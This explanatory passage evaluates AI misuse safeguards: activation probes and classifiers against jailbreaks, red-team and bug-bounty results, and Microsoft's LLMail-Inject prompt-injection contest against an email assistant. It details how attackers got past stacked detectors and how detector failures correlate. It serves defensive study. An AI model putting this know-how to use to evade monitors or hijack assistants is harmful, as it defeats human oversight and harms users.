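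The stronger test used paid red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. Cunningham and colleagues also counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

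| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 |

After about 1,736 hours of work, the red-teamers had found one high-risk vulnerability in the system with the probe and no universal jailbreak. That is an impressive record for a system that flags one exchange in 2,000, but it is much weaker evidence that the probe itself improved robustness. If attacks succeeded as often as they did against the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none nearly half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of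 the time. The saving in computation is better established, since the new system uses about an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade.

Results from a bounty programme also depend on who takes part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

These results look far better than Google DeepMind's, but the two teams measured different things. A prompt counts against the Gemini probe if the probe misses it once, while a universal jailbreak has to work on eight questions. Harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction are also easier to distinguish from ordinary work than harmful requests about code are. Part of the advantage may still be real, because Anthropic's probe reads the reply, and Bailey and colleagues found that monitors that read the reply were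 harder to evade.

Evading detection may also lower the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation of defenses. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that an attacker who keeps searching could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

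Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to flag such misuse in real time. Claude Fable 5, released in June, also screens internal activations first, and a classifier then makes the final decision on flagged traffic, according to SC Media. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek reports that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak.

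Some of this robustness comes from blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers block some benign and low-risk requests as a precaution, and Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to early figures, at most 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard. That figure includes real misuse and counts whole sessions rather than single requests, but it is still a much looser budget than 0.05%.

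### The missing anomaly detector

None of these accounts describes an anomaly detector running on hidden states beside a probe. The production designs from Google DeepMind and Anthropic both pair a probe with a language model that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's comparable system as starting with a lightweight classifier for sensitive topics. There is no public record of how an anomaly detector performs in production, though a developer could run one without disclosing it.

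The need to keep false alarms rare may be part of the reason. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding Mahalanobis distance helped very little at a 0.5% false-positive rate, and Anthropic's system flags at a tenth of that rate. Production traffic also keeps changing. An anomaly detector fitted to short prompts would probably flag a harmless million-token prompt, just as the detector Feng and colleagues tested flagged almost everything in Swahili.

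In a cascade, an anomaly detector's alarm would only send an exchange to a second classifier, so the operator could let the detector flag several percent of harmless traffic. These false alarms would require more computation instead of causing refusals. But the second classifier would then have to recognize harm that the probe had missed, and the final decision would no longer depend on whether the hidden states were unusual.

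### The LLMail-Inject competition

The best public record of people with limited access attacking stacked defences comes from a contest that Microsoft helped organize. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds, held between December 2024 and April 2025, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could read a user's inbox and send messages. Each email was an attempted prompt injection, meant to make the assistant send a message that the user had not asked for.

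The organizers used four defences. Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shield and a language model acting as a judge each looked for injected instructions. Spotlighting marked outside text and told the assistant not to obey it. TaskTracker read activations, applying a linear probe to the difference between the model's hidden states before and after it read the emails. TaskTracker learns from labelled examples, as a harmfulness probe does, so it is not an anomaly detector. In the stacked setting, an email had to get past all four defences.

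Entrants knew in general terms how each defence worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the tool that sent messages. They could not see the assistant's reply or any detector's score. After each attempt, they received yes-or-no answers on whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the recipient and content were right. Failed attempts carried no penalty. This feedback gave entrants far less information than a gradient would, but more than most real attackers get, because they could tell whether a detector had flagged the email or the model had ignored the instruction.

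The table covers the most complex task, in which the message had to include a confidential figure from another email. The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and show what share of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. The last column shows the share of successful first-round attacks, across all tasks, that each detector caught when the organizers later replayed them.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Caught in replay |
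|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 55 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 | 76.1% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 535 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

Stacking the four defences roughly halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence. Still, more teams got past all four than the roughly 4% expected if beating each defence were independent of beating the others. Teams that were good at beating one defence were evidently good at beating the rest, and an email may get past several detectors because it reads like ordinary office correspondence. The percentages match small fractions such as 9 of 17 and 7 of 22, so each may be based on only about 20 teams.

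The stack also raised more false alarms than any single detector. On 1,000 real workplace emails, each detector alone flagged at most 5.7%, while the stack, which flags an email whenever any detector fires, flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues say this rate would be too high for deployment. Tightening every threshold to lower it would let some of the blocked attacks through.

The replays show more clearly how an activation probe and a text classifier combine. Together they caught 89.0% of the attacks, compared with the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent, so an attack that evades one is only slightly more likely than average to evade the other. This supports combining detectors that use different information. However, most entrants were attacking one defence at a time, and the joint attacks on image classifiers showed that such low overlap can disappear when an attacker targets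 both detectors.

Recall per attack is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If a stack misses 0.2% of working attacks at random, someone who submits 500 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The average of 535 attempts against the judge leaves out teams that gave up, so the typical effort was higher. Sending 535 emails is a lot of work for a person, but a program can do it easily unless the service suspends accounts that keep setting off alarms.

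The second round had stronger defences, and no team beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers changed the classifier, the probe's underlying models, the judge's prompt and the assistant's instructions, and added a blocklist of earlier attacks, so they cannot attribute the result to any one change. A leaderboard snapshot from the tasks in which the assistant read only two emails isolates the effect of stacking a little better. Between three and six teams had beaten each single detector on GPT-4o-mini, but none had beaten the stack.

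In the first round, the assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of detected emails but only 4% of undetected ones. Evading a detector may make an attack less effective, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from these totals because part of the gap comes from how the organizers counted. Entrants sometimes submitted harmless emails to see what the detectors would flag. Every email sent against spotlighting alone also counted as undetected, although spotlighting is meant to stop the assistant from obeying.

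### Attacks that nobody counts

LLMail-Inject measures what hundreds of motivated people achieved with yes-or-no feedback, and how long it took them. It cannot rule out better attacks, because none of the entrants could compute gradients through the deployed system, and a defence that holds for five weeks may still be broken later. Likewise, 1,736 hours of red-teaming cannot rule out better attacks.

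Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores a technique as less severe if it takes months of specialist work to find. By that standard, a detector that makes attacks harder to find is useful even if a white-box attacker could defeat it.

The contest's organizers could count every success because software checked whether the assistant had sent the message, but a live service has no such check. The 0.05% flag rate on Claude's traffic includes only what the system detected, and it would fall if the system raised fewer false alarms or missed more attacks. Anthropic also invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. These reports reveal attacks the monitors missed, but only from people willing to report them, and criminals have strong reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret.
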